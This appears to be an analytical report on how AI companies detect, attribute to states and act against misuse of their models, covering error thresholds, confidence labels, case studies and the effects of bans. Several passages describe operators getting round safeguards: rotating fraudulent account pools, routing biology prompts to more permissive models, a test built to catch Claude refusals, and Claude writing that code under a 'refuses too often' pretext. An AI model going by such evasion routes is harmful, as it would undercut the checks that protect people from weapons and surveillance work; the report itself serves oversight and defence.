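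The method works only if the investigator can reach the agent and the AI company keeps a record of what the agent read, which zero data retention rules out. It also fails if the operator runs the AI model on their own computers, because no AI company then has a record to search. It identifies an account rather than a person, so a stolen API key leads to the key's owner. The researchers want AI companies to log every search request, accept requests only from authorised parties and review each match before acting. Those safeguards would matter a great deal if a government asked who ran an agent that was embarrassing it.

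### How much error each response can tolerate

A list that is accurate enough for one response may be far too inaccurate for another. Let p be the chance that a flagged account belongs to an operator, B the benefit of acting against an operator, and H the harm of doing the same thing to an innocent customer. Acting is worthwhile when p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p > H ÷ (B + H).

If finding one operator justifies checking 200 innocent accounts, human review makes sense whenever p is above 0.5%. In the invented example, the first signal's list just passes that threshold, but there may not be enough staff to review it. At ten minutes per account, one person would need more than eight years to check all 100,790 accounts, but only about a month to check the 900 with both independent signals. Review also intrudes on customers' privacy, so a sensible investigator checks account records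 before reading any conversations.

An automatic check can make even more errors and still be useful if it only triggers a closer check. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set their detector to flag at most 5% of harmless records of AI agents at work. At that setting it caught 93.1% of the harmful segments, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%. A 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for punishing anyone, but a company can accept it if a false alarm only triggers a slower, more careful monitor.

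A warning does little harm to an innocent customer, so a company can send warnings even if many of them are mistaken. However, an operator who receives one learns that something attracted attention, and perhaps what. A company that wants to trace the rest of a network has a reason to wait before sending a warning.

Limits on what an account can do are useful when a request is dangerous whoever makes it. Anthropic's classifiers blocked high-risk biology on its stronger models, so the researcher planning bird flu experiments spent several weeks using two of its weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help. The company didn't have to know who the researcher was for this to work. Vaccine researchers with similar questions also lose the stronger models for that work, but they keep their accounts.

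A ban needs much stronger evidence than an investigation because the customer may lose their work and the tool they need to do it. If wrongly banning someone is as bad as correctly banning an operator is good, p, the probability that the account belongs to an operator, must be above 50%, and even the list with two independent signals falls short. The threshold should be lower for someone trying to make a virus more transmissible than for someone writing propaganda that hardly anyone reads.

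Banning a whole cluster of accounts requires particular care. In its weapons cases, Anthropic says it banned every account it could link to the people involved, including the Russian drone team's eight freelance accounts. If investigators are 90% sure of each of eight links, and their errors are independent, there is a 43% chance that all eight are right. An appeal lets a wrongly banned customer supply evidence that the company lacks, such as a contract or a plane ticket, although a North Korean worker with a paid facilitator might also be able to supply a contract.

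## Attributing accounts to a state, and how reliable that is

To find out who is behind a set of linked accounts, investigators have to work out whether one person or group runs them, where those people are, which organisation they work for, and who gives the orders. Each answer is usually harder to get than the one before, because an AI company knows a lot about what its customers do but very little about who instructs them.

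### From an account to a government

A mistake about who runs an account makes every later judgement unreliable. Investigators can miss links between accounts or mistake several people for one. For example, Anthropic found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was silently passing some of its customers' requests to Claude. Those customers included an IT operator working with data from a Russian agency associated with the Ministry of Defence, and engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police. An investigator who assumed that all this traffic came from one customer could have wrongly concluded that Russia and China were running a joint operation.

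Language and working hours give some idea of where an operator is. In June 2025 OpenAI described accounts used to write messages for three supposed news and advisory firms. The users wrote in Chinese and mostly worked during mainland Chinese business hours, and OpenAI judged that they were probably in China. Even together, these two clues don't rule out Taiwan or Singapore, which share China's time zone and where many people also write Chinese.

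To name an organisation, investigators need something that ties the account to it, such as an internal document, a contract or a company server. OpenAI connected many comments praising the Philippine president to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. The operators had also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches about five TikTok channels they had set up to promote his agenda. OpenAI presumed that the company had a client but did not name one.

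Showing that a state directs an account's operators requires evidence of instructions, payments or a reporting line, and few published cases include any. One exception involves two Iranian units that had 16 Claude accounts between them. The units shared no code or staff, but both built software for Arman, a surveillance system that held files on people's beliefs, criminal records and social media accounts. Anthropic also found evidence that the units were responding to tasks set by senior officials. It has high confidence that they were associated with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies.

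A government that benefits from an operation may have nothing to do with it. The Bangladeshi propagandist who rotated through 29 accounts favoured the Awami League party, and some of the fake news also suited India, but Anthropic found no evidence that the party or any state directed or funded the work. A government may also know about an operation it didn't order, so saying that it knew is a much weaker claim than saying that it directed the work. La Nación (2026) reported that in September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of copying American models "likely with Chinese government awareness".

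### What a confidence level means

Investigators often attach a confidence level to an attribution, using labels similar to those of American intelligence agencies. For the agencies, high confidence means the evidence is good and usually comes from several sources, though the judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the evidence is plausible but thin, and low confidence means it is fragmentary or doubtful.

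Anthropic used all three confidence levels in its September 2026 report without defining them. Readers therefore can't tell whether medium confidence means Anthropic expects to be right 60% or 80% of the time, or whether two of its investigators would rate the same case the same way.

A rating also covers only the claim it is attached to. In the Chinese "public opinion monitoring" case, Anthropic had high confidence that one actor ran both groups of accounts, and medium confidence that this actor was a contractor for government clients. It thought the clients were "likely" connected to state security or to the party's propaganda and influence bodies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first claim has a 95% chance of being right, the second a 70% chance if the first is right, and the third a 60% chance if the other two are. The chance that all three are right is then only about 40%,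 so a news story that mentioned only the high confidence would mislead its readers.

Many attributions have no rating and rely on phrases such as "linked to" or "consistent with". The choice of phrase can change the claim. For example, Anthropic first described the Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic as "state-aligned" and later in the same account as "state-directed", but only the second term means that a government gave the orders.

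### Ruling out other explanations

A careful investigator lists who else might be responsible and looks for evidence that fits one candidate better than the rest. Evidence that fits a spy and a criminal equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so collecting more of it doesn't help tell them apart.

Criminals usually want money, and their actions tend to reveal it. Hackers connected with ShinyHunters put more than a terabyte of data stolen from a technology company on a public website to pressure the company into paying. A spy would normally want the theft to go unnoticed. But seeking money doesn't rule out a government, because North Korea's hackers steal cryptocurrency for the state.

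A commercial contractor often works for unrelated clients. The French advertising agency LKM had Claude rewrite the same news stories in opposite political directions for different audiences, which a government's own propaganda office would have little reason to do. The Kenyan operator used the same template for political tweets and shop adverts. Evidence like this suggests that someone was paying for the work but isn't enough to identify them.

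Freelancers can also work for a state without belonging to it. Anthropic concluded that the Russian drone team was a small freelance group, not a state entity. But the team had ties to a regional university with a federal research centre, and it claimed funding from two Russian technology programmes and the Ministry of Defence.

Someone may also leave false clues to make an operation look like another country's, known as a false flag. Investigators can weigh each clue by how hard it would be to fake. Working Beijing office hours or writing prompts in Russian is much easier than getting hold of a server that a known Russian group has used for years. Private instructions to a chatbot used to be fairly trustworthy evidence because few operators expected an investigator to read them. They may be becoming less trustworthy because AI companies now publish the vocabulary and document titles that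 gave earlier operators away, and a forger can copy them.

Anthropic says skill is no longer much help in telling these groups apart. Yet in the same report it cited the breadth and sophistication of a Chinese user's research into directed-energy weapons as evidence of "state-grade tradecraft". The user's claim to edit an internal defence intelligence publication is better evidence, if it is true.

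### Five judgements, from weak to strong

OpenAI and Anthropic have varied widely in how certain they were about who was behind an account. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) covers a group of Korean-speaking malware developers that the company declined to attribute. The other four cases come from OpenAI's June 2025 report and Anthropic's September 2026 report.

| Case | Where the operators were | Who they were | Who they worked for |
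|---|---|---|---|
| Fake job applicants (OpenAI) | Not determined | Organisers and probable contractors | Behaviour consistent with North Korean schemes |
| Korean-language malware (OpenAI) | Hours fit China, Japan or Korea | Not determined | No attribution |
| Recruiting Uyghurs in Syria (Anthropic) | China | A contractor, low confidence | Chinese state security |
| "Public opinion monitoring" (Anthropic) | China | A contractor, medium confidence | Government clients, probably in security or propaganda |
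| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood (Anthropic) | Not stated | One person | Officials of the United Arab Emirates, high confidence |

In the job applicants' case, OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. They may have had different nationalities, since some of the probable contractors seemed to be in Africa. Even knowing exactly where a contractor lived wouldn't have revealed who was organising the scheme. A payment traced to a known North Korean worker would have been better evidence, but OpenAI reported none.

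OpenAI came closer to attributing the Korean-language group. It found indicators that overlapped with those in a report by the security company Trellix on hackers who targeted South Korean diplomatic missions. The users' language, subjects and working hours were also consistent with North Korean hackers. Many accounts were active during the same short periods, and each seemed to have its own job, such as converting browser extensions or setting up a VPN, which suggests an organised team.

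Some of this evidence also fits Korean-speaking criminals. The users drafted phishing emails about cryptocurrency, and South Korea shares North Korea's time zone. The diplomatic targets are much harder to explain as crime, but they come from Trellix's report, and OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious files from those attacks. OpenAI also didn't publish which indicators overlapped, so outsiders can't tell how distinctive the match was.

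OpenAI said it could not "independently" make an attribution and that it blocks access from North Korea. The block is weak evidence either way, because many North Koreans who work online for their government live abroad, including in China. OpenAI's caution was sensible, because if it had named North Korea based on other researchers' suspicions, readers would probably have counted the same suspicions twice.

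Anthropic was more certain that the Uyghur operation served the Chinese state than it was about what kind of organisation ran it. The operator looked for people whose relatives were still in Xinjiang, the Uyghur region of China. Anthropic argues that only someone working with China's domestic security agencies could use those relatives as leverage. The operator also wrote up conversations with potential recruits in a form that seemed meant for a case officer, the person who manages an agency's informants.

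But the same operator drafted bids and brochures for selling surveillance platforms to Chinese government offices, and an officer of a security agency would have no obvious reason to bid for the agency's contracts. Anthropic concluded, with low confidence, that the operator was probably a contractor. Anthropic doesn't explain why its confidence was low, but the evidence is mixed. A contractor might sell software and also recruit informants, though agencies usually recruit informants themselves.

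In the "public opinion monitoring" case, there was less evidence that the operator might be an official. The user had Claude turn 15 to more than 30 foreign news articles a day into briefings for officials, kept a manual with numbered versions, and used the language of China's "three warfares" doctrine, which covers psychological, legal and public opinion warfare. A supplier with a standing order would produce this kind of work, but a government office might too, and there was no invoice or contract to settle the question. This is presumably why Anthropic's confidence stayed at medium.

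The attribution in the Emirati case is the strongest of the five because several kinds of private evidence supported the same conclusion. Anthropic found the file of standing instructions that named senior officials as the intended recipients, and it also found that the operator paid for the network of about 300 fake influencer accounts that spread the material. An internal report described that network's apparent independence as its "greatest strategic asset".

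The operator's targets also pointed to the Emirates. The operator compiled files on United Nations experts who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan, and wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, making sure that neither speech mentioned the Emirates. The operator kept the country's name out of everything the public would see, whereas a forger trying to frame the Emirates would have wanted it to come out.

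However, a consultant hoping to impress the officials might also have named them as recipients, and Anthropic couldn't confirm that any of the files or testimony reached their intended audience. There is very good evidence that the work was for Emirati officials and somewhat weaker evidence that they ordered it, although Anthropic's heading calls the operation "UAE-directed".

### The students in Changsha

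Anthropic knew a lot about the hackers in Changsha but could not say who, if anyone, they worked for. Of the two undergraduates it identified, one had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic calls the group's work espionage but gives no confidence level.

Several things suggest the group worked for a government. It scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and South-East Asia. Its AI agents collected American military publications, then scored and summarised them in the style of an intelligence report. The summaries went to a distribution portal, which suggests somebody else was reading them.

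Ambitious students might do much of this without a sponsor. The military documents were public. Working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) would impress an employer that hires hackers. A student practising for a career in intelligence might also choose the same targets and report formats as intelligence agencies.

The group's choice of victims makes a government sponsor less likely. According to Anthropic, all of its hands-on break-ins were against victims in China, although its automated tools searched for targets worldwide. One victim, an education technology company, lost hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data. A Chinese security agency could probably get such data by asking. A criminal could sell it, and a beginner might have broken into whatever was easiest. But the group also obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a South-East Asian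 government agency, data that a foreign intelligence service might well want.

The group may also have had more than one purpose, since its members ran separate projects with shared tools. One member could have been selling information to a government client while another practised for job interviews. The best evidence of state direction would be the names of the portal's readers, or a message asking for a particular document. Until someone finds such evidence, "state-aligned" is a fair description of the document collection, but the break-ins in China need a different explanation.

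News coverage oversimplified the case. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) at one point describes the hackers as "two Chinese undergraduates", but Anthropic identified two students among several operators and didn't say what the others did for a living. Leaving out the others makes it easy to conclude that the whole operation was a student project.

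### Iranian officials who named their employers

The three Iranian propaganda teams mostly identified themselves in conversation. One worked for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of Iran's culture ministry. Another worked for a regional office of Islamic propaganda and ran what it called a cognitive warfare command room from a seminary in Mashhad. The third worked for the Bina Cultural Observatory, which belongs to a national propaganda organisation.

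A user's claim to work for a state is weak evidence by itself. In June 2025 a ChatGPT user who was producing fake social media comments claimed to work for China's Propaganda Department, but OpenAI found no independent evidence of this. People may exaggerate their importance, and some tell a chatbot they are officials because they think it will give better answers.

Anthropic had more evidence in the Iranian cases. The users' documents had the institutions' branding in their footers and included a portfolio of influence projects for the ministry and plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Public sources confirmed the roles of the people running the Mashhad command room. In the Bina case, Anthropic used public sources and the account's technical records to link the operation to a director-level official. Investigators also found channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful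 military force, distributing the content on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service.

Public records can confirm that a named person runs an office, but anyone can look up that person and claim to be them. The records are much more convincing when the user reveals something that outsiders couldn't have known and that later turns out to be true. Content that appears in a private chat before it appears on an institution's channels is good evidence of this kind, provided that investigators can show the order. The account's technical records may also have helped, but Anthropic doesn't say what they contained.

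These attributions are probably right. A false flag would have required someone to produce months of tedious planning documents for three separate institutions, while using VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide a connection to Iran that they wanted investigators to find. But knowing a user's employer doesn't show who approved a campaign. Anthropic says each operator worked "within or on behalf of" an institution, which could mean an employee or a contractor.

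### The dispute over the November 2025 espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to "a Chinese state-sponsored group". In a blog post with the same title, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in that attribution. It did not explain in either document how it had identified the hackers.

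Reporters and security researchers noticed gaps in what Anthropic had disclosed. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, pointed out that Anthropic had not said how it identified the hackers or which organisations they had attacked. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. An information security consultant quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, said that defenders had not received a single indicator or "attribution hint".

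Murray (2025) explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without the omitted indicators, organisations can't check whether the same attackers have been in their own networks. The indicators might also have let outsiders test the attribution. If a server in the campaign had appeared in earlier Chinese operations, researchers who had studied those operations could have confirmed the match or offered another explanation.

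Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave CyberScoop some of the missing reasons. The campaign's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and the targets were what he would expect China's Ministry of State Security to choose. The hackers kept office hours "like a standard bureaucrat", took weekends off and appeared to stop work during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he couldn't reveal, and that Anthropic had given indicators to companies and research groups it has sharing agreements with but didn't want to publish them.

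The overlap in infrastructure may be the best of this evidence, but outsiders don't know how extensive it is or who else used the same servers. The office hours fit much of East Asia. The holiday might be more informative if people elsewhere in the region worked through it, but Klein doesn't identify it in published remarks. The choice of targets fits Chinese intelligence but also other countries' spies, since many governments want access to technology companies and foreign ministries.

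Some critics also doubted the attribution because they questioned why Chinese state hackers would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that they would choose one whose owner was likely to catch them when they could have built something privately. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. The Grugq, a well-known security researcher, asked why China's hackers needed Anthropic if the country was doing so well in AI.

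Later cases make that objection to Chinese involvement in the 2025 campaign less persuasive, though they don't show who was behind it. In 2026 OpenAI linked a ChatGPT user to Chinese law enforcement, and Anthropic found Chinese police and state security offices using Claude for daily work. Chinese officials evidently use American models despite the risk. Saade's theory is also difficult to test, because a group that wanted attention and a group that was careless would leave the same traces.

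Beijing rejected the accusation. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said he was "not familiar with the specifics", complained about groundless accusations, and said that China opposes hacking. The denial is almost worthless as evidence because the ministry would probably have said the same whether or not the accusation was true. But Lin was right that Anthropic had published no evidence for the attribution.

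On the same day, Anthropic corrected an unrelated error. Its blog post had claimed the AI made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says it made thousands of requests, often several per second. The mistake doesn't affect the attribution, but it shows the company's checks missed an error in a dramatic figure, and outsiders can't check for similar mistakes in evidence they haven't seen.

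In September 2026 Anthropic described the same operation as "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". "Suspected" is clearly weaker than high confidence, and the sentence no longer mentions China. Anthropic didn't explain the change or say it had revised its view. It may have new doubts, or a writer may have chosen a cautious phrase for a passing reference. The attribution to China remains plausible, but anyone citing it as established should mention both versions.

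Anthropic seems to have responded to the complaint about indicators but not the one about attribution. Its September 2026 report lists indicators for many cases, including the Russian espionage operation. These help potential victims search their networks, but they don't show how much weight Anthropic gave each piece of evidence when judging who was responsible.

### What outside confirmation adds

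Other organisations can make an attribution more reliable if they have separate evidence. In the Russian espionage case, the hackers broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels to infect the devices of people connected with Ukraine. Anthropic says Microsoft published a report on the same method in July 2026 and called it CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft presumably saw the attacks from the victims' side, while Anthropic saw the hackers building and running their tools.

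Anthropic also says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links this actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian hacking group. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the US government has connected Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Attributing a Claude account to the SVR therefore requires showing that the account belongs to the hotel hackers, that the hackers are Midnight Blizzard, and that Midnight Blizzard is the SVR. Anthropic's own evidence is strongest for the first claim, because the hackers used Claude to run the operation. For the other two, Anthropic relies mostly on what companies and governments had already concluded. One operator spoke Russian, used the name "JackPoterz" and targeted Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers, which fits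 Russian intelligence but doesn't identify a particular agency.

The group also stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government body, which either a large intelligence service or a criminal who sells personal data might want. The attribution to Russian intelligence is still strong, given how much of the group's effort went into targeting Ukraine's government and military. The specific match to Midnight Blizzard is less certain, and Anthropic's phrase "consistent with" is appropriately cautious.

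Confirmation is less independent when it comes from the group that first suggested the answer. In the Central African Republic case, All Eyes on Wagner both prompted the inquiry and confirmed who was involved. The project's own research had found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded Radio Lengo Songo in 2017. This was the station that carried the propaganda, so the finding is useful evidence about it. But Anthropic knew what the project suspected before it began investigating, so their agreement is less convincing than if two teams had reached the same name separately.

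The connection to Moscow in that case also depends on a judgement about who controls Politology, a Wagner influence unit. Anthropic linked the user to the unit and says the SVR is thought to have taken control of it in late 2023. No published message shows the SVR instructing this user, who may have had considerable freedom over daily work.

Documents that predate an investigation can be particularly good evidence because nobody could have written them to fit it. Anthropic thinks an account building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf was run by, or for, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a commercial surveillance company. The account's work closely matched a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in February 2023, after finding it among files leaked from Colombia's military. The match helps to identify the company but not its customer,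 and Anthropic says only that the platform probably served Arabic-speaking clients in the Gulf.

Court cases provide the strongest confirmation, because investigators can seize devices and bank records, and defendants can challenge the evidence. Christina Chapman's prosecution confirmed how North Korean workers used laptop farms. The evidence came from her house and accounts, so it showed that the scheme AI companies describe is real but did not test whether they had correctly identified any particular ChatGPT or Claude account. Governments are also rarely able to arrest operators who live in Russia, China, Iran or North Korea.

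### Unknown error rates and competing interests

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how often its attributions turn out to be wrong. They would struggle to calculate it, because attributions are seldom confirmed or refuted. Suppose courts or leaked documents settled ten high-confidence attributions, and all ten were right. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true error rate could be as high as about 26% (at the 95% confidence level, since 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). But they wouldn't be a random sample, because the cases that come to light are likely to be those with careless operators or plenty of outside evidence, which are also the easiest to get right.

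The companies could still test their methods. They could take old clusters whose operators were later identified through other evidence, remove the names, and ask investigators who hadn't worked on the cases to attribute them. Two teams could also rate the same new cases separately. If they often disagreed about whether the evidence deserved medium or high confidence, readers would know to give little weight to the difference between those ratings.

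Shared proxies are a likely source of attribution errors, because an investigator who identifies one customer may wrongly assume that others using the same proxy work for the same employer. Anthropic's team looks for this problem and caught it in the orthopoxvirus case. The most worrying errors would be those nobody noticed, which can't appear in a report.

The companies' interests could also push them towards accusing a state, because a campaign by a foreign intelligence service attracts more attention than one by unidentified hackers and supports the argument that governments need AI companies' help. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the November 2025 report that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun believed that Anthropic wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence. He had an interest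 too, since Meta competed with Anthropic and had released open models.

Politics can affect which cases become public. Anthropic published its accusations against Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in September 2026, two days after the US agencies' advisory on the same subject and shortly before planned talks between Presidents Trump and Xi. La Nación reported that China's foreign ministry called the agencies' claims "unfounded accusations or smears". Anthropic's report attributes none of the operations it describes to the US government. American agencies may have less need for disguised accounts because they can often buy AI services openly, but an American company might also be less willing to look for such accounts or publish what it found.

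Some evidence suggests that the companies do not blame governments too readily. OpenAI did not name North Korea in the Korean-language malware case, though it could easily have done so and few readers would have objected. Anthropic reported no evidence of government direction in the French, Bangladeshi and Kenyan propaganda cases, and described the Russian drone team as freelancers. It also named one government that is friendly with Washington, the United Arab Emirates. The companies would deserve much less trust if they always found a hostile state behind the accounts.

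## What banning, watching and sharing information achieve

An AI company that finds a suspicious account can ban it immediately, leave it open to trace the rest of the network, limit it to weaker models, warn the people its user is targeting, or tell other companies and governments. Companies often do several of these together. They publish a fair amount about these responses but little about what the operators did next.

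### Banning at once or watching first

An immediate ban is most justified when an account can do damage within hours. Criminals connected with ShinyHunters, whom Anthropic caught using Claude, once went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. State hackers use similar tools, so several break-ins may happen while investigators watch such an account for a week.

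But a ban, like a warning, alerts the operator. If investigators have found only some of the accounts, the operator can abandon the rest, change payment cards and proxies, and start again more carefully. The company also loses future conversations that might have revealed who employs the operator.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator runs ten equally harmful accounts and investigators have found three. If they wait ten days to find the other seven before banning any, they allow 30 account-days of use that an immediate ban would have prevented. Banning all ten then prevents seven more account-days of use each day than banning three would have, so it takes a little over four days to make up for the wait. If the operator can replace all ten accounts within four days, waiting does more harm than good, unless the investigators learned something that helps them recognise the replacements.

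A company can also ban accounts one by one while it investigates, as Anthropic did in 2025 with the espionage campaign run through Claude Code. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations. With proxy services, it now tries to identify the organisation using the accounts and act against the whole organisation, which presumably means leaving some accounts open in the meantime.

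Sanctions limit how long an American company can watch a North Korean account. US companies generally may not provide services to the North Korean government, so a company that knowingly kept such an account open could be breaking the law. It would have good reason to talk to the authorities before doing so.

### Limiting an account to weaker models

Restrictions can reduce the help an operator gets without ending it. Anthropic's classifiers kept the bird flu researcher off its stronger models, but the researcher still exchanged thousands of messages with the weaker ones about designing studies, analysing data and writing up results. Anthropic thinks a more capable model would have helped substantially more.

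Restrictions can also send people to other models. Zhipu, the Chinese AI company, wanted to train its own models on the hacking skills of Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu's employees gave up on it and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker. Zhipu was acting as a company, but a government's hackers could compare safeguards in the same way. Restricting one model achieves little if people can use a similarly capable one instead.

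Weaker models are also good enough for much of what state-directed operators want. Almost any recent chatbot can polish a police report or answer a manager's email. Limiting a North Korean IT worker to a weaker model might make their code worse, but it wouldn't stop them from writing to colleagues. Restricting access to stronger models is most useful for hindering work that is both dangerous and difficult.

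### Operators who came back

The platform that served virologists in countries where Claude isn't available got one of the most thorough responses in the published cases. In May 2026, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform. It also worked with partners to take down the relay networks that hid the users' locations, and told government authorities and the other affected AI companies what it had found. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

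The operator had already built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. They then changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if Claude received a prompt it would normally reject. Claude wrote much of this code, because the developer presented it as a fix for a model that refused too often. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

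Anthropic doesn't say whether its investigators watched this happen or pieced it together afterwards. If they were watching, they learned that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal, but Claude was helping with it in the meantime. If they weren't, an operator they had just banned evaded them. The other AI companies knew about the platform by then, but Anthropic doesn't report what they did.

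No government is known to have ordered Alibaba's campaign to harvest Claude's reasoning, but Alibaba also had replacement accounts ready. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, or roughly 1.6 million a day. It hasn't published how much the traffic fell between the two pools, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban delayed Alibaba by hours or weeks.

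Smaller operators can replace accounts too. The Bangladeshi propagandist's 1,500 known headlines amount to only three or four batches per account, although the true total may be higher. If each account was used that little, losing one is a minor nuisance. Anthropic expects the propagandist to return and has built detection around the fixed format of the requests.

Operators who return after a ban may change their behavior in ways that suggest the ban partly worked. In October 2024 OpenAI reported banning accounts behind "Stop News", a Russian operation that posted propaganda on websites posing as African and British news outlets. A year later, OpenAI banned the operation again. By then it was using ChatGPT to write video scripts, apparently for other companies' video tools, and making far fewer images. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign disinformation, dates the drop in images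 to when OpenAI and Meta published their reports.

When Stop News returned, its main X account had 172 followers and no post got more than four retweets, although one TikTok video reached 63,300 views. OpenAI also lowered its rating of the operation's reach because researchers had found that its supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. The operation may therefore never have had much of an audience to lose to a ban. OpenAI's June 2025 report lists another returning influence operation, STORM-2035, which is linked to Iran.

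It can be hard to tell whether a banned operation has returned. OpenAI banned a small Chinese network, which it called "Nine—emdash Line", for writing posts about the South China Sea and Hong Kong activists. In June 2026 OpenAI found that an X account in a newer Chinese operation had posted images previously shared by the older network's accounts, but said the overlap was not enough to prove a connection. The newer operators might be the same people, their colleagues, or strangers who had copied the images.

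### Work that continued without the account

A ban can't take back what a model has already produced. After Anthropic banned the Malian consultant, the phone-interception system kept running on local models. It could still write an intelligence file on any phone number without requiring a court order, recognise a speaker's voice across SIM cards, and flag people who used encryption or VPNs. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures.

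The service will need another engineer or another model to repair and extend the system, so the ban may matter more in a year than it did at first. Banning the account before the system was finished would have achieved far more. Anthropic doesn't say how long the consultant had been working on it.

Anthropic says that its bans in the weapons cases "shut down the whole operation" each time. That can't be true of the group in northern Yemen, which had already built simulation software that worked offline, without Claude. The ban shut down only the group's known use of Claude.

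The Iranian units that built software for the Arman surveillance system had also finished some of their tools, including a Firefox extension that was disguised as a prayer-times utility and collected users' identities from social networks. Anthropic banned the units' 16 accounts, but the bans did not affect copies of the extension that people had already installed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could probably do more about those copies than an AI company.

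Losing a chatbot may barely affect a propaganda operation if people do most of the work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that the operators of the Russian front organisation in Latin America used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior. Closing the accounts left them to write those reports without it. Antoniuk reports that the organisation's local employees appeared to have produced much of its published research themselves.

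OpenAI rated this operation at the second-highest of six levels on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence campaign spreads. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had never before disrupted one at that level. So the influence operation with the greatest reach was one that depended little on ChatGPT for its content.

Social media accounts can also stay active after their operators are banned from the chatbot that wrote the posts. OpenAI notes that Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, found part of the "Nine—emdash Line" network still running on X after the operators had lost their ChatGPT accounts. In the Japanese campaign, social networks removed nearly 200 of the operation's accounts within days, according to the Chinese police user's report to a superior. But OpenAI found accounts posting a corrected version of the hashtag in November, so the removals didn't end the campaign.

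### Bans that may have come in time

Anthropic's best claim to have stopped a propaganda network early is the case of LKM, the French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but there was little sign that real people were reading them. Anthropic banned the agency and shared the sites' addresses and an identifier linking them so that other companies could act against them.

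The ban came before LKM's sites had found an audience, but they had probably been running for months. LKM registered them in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards. Some of the articles aimed to raise the sites' ranking in search results, which takes time, so the sites might have found readers later. But Anthropic says that most of the propaganda it discovered drew little or no genuine engagement, so LKM's sites might have failed without a ban.

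The surveillance company S2T is a clearer example, because Anthropic banned the account while the product was still a pilot. The user had built tools to sort social media users by location, political views and demographic group, and had prepared more than 255 fake accounts. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages, such as infiltrating private groups, against real people. Anthropic also told partners who track the surveillance industry what to look for.

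However, S2T didn't depend on Claude to enter the business. The leaked brochure for its similar product predates Claude's public release. The company could presumably finish the new product with other tools, so the ban probably delayed it.

The Russian drone-swarm team lost its accounts within four months of starting the project. By then it had tested its swarm only in simulation and loaded code onto some circuit boards. Anthropic reports no attack with the drones. But Claude Code had saved its work in the team's own files, so the team kept everything written before the ban.

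No case in these reports shows that a ban ended a state-directed operation for good. A company can't tell from its own data whether a banned operator gave up or returned unnoticed. Outside evidence can sometimes show which happened, for example if a propaganda site stops publishing on the day its author loses an account.

### Moving to other models

Many operators already use several companies' models before anyone bans them, so they can replace a banned account in minutes. The Russian who wrote articles for African news sites asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and later gave it an image that Gemini had apparently made. The Chinese-speaking hackers who targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry asked ChatGPT how to automate phishing with DeepSeek, though OpenAI couldn't tell whether they went ahead.

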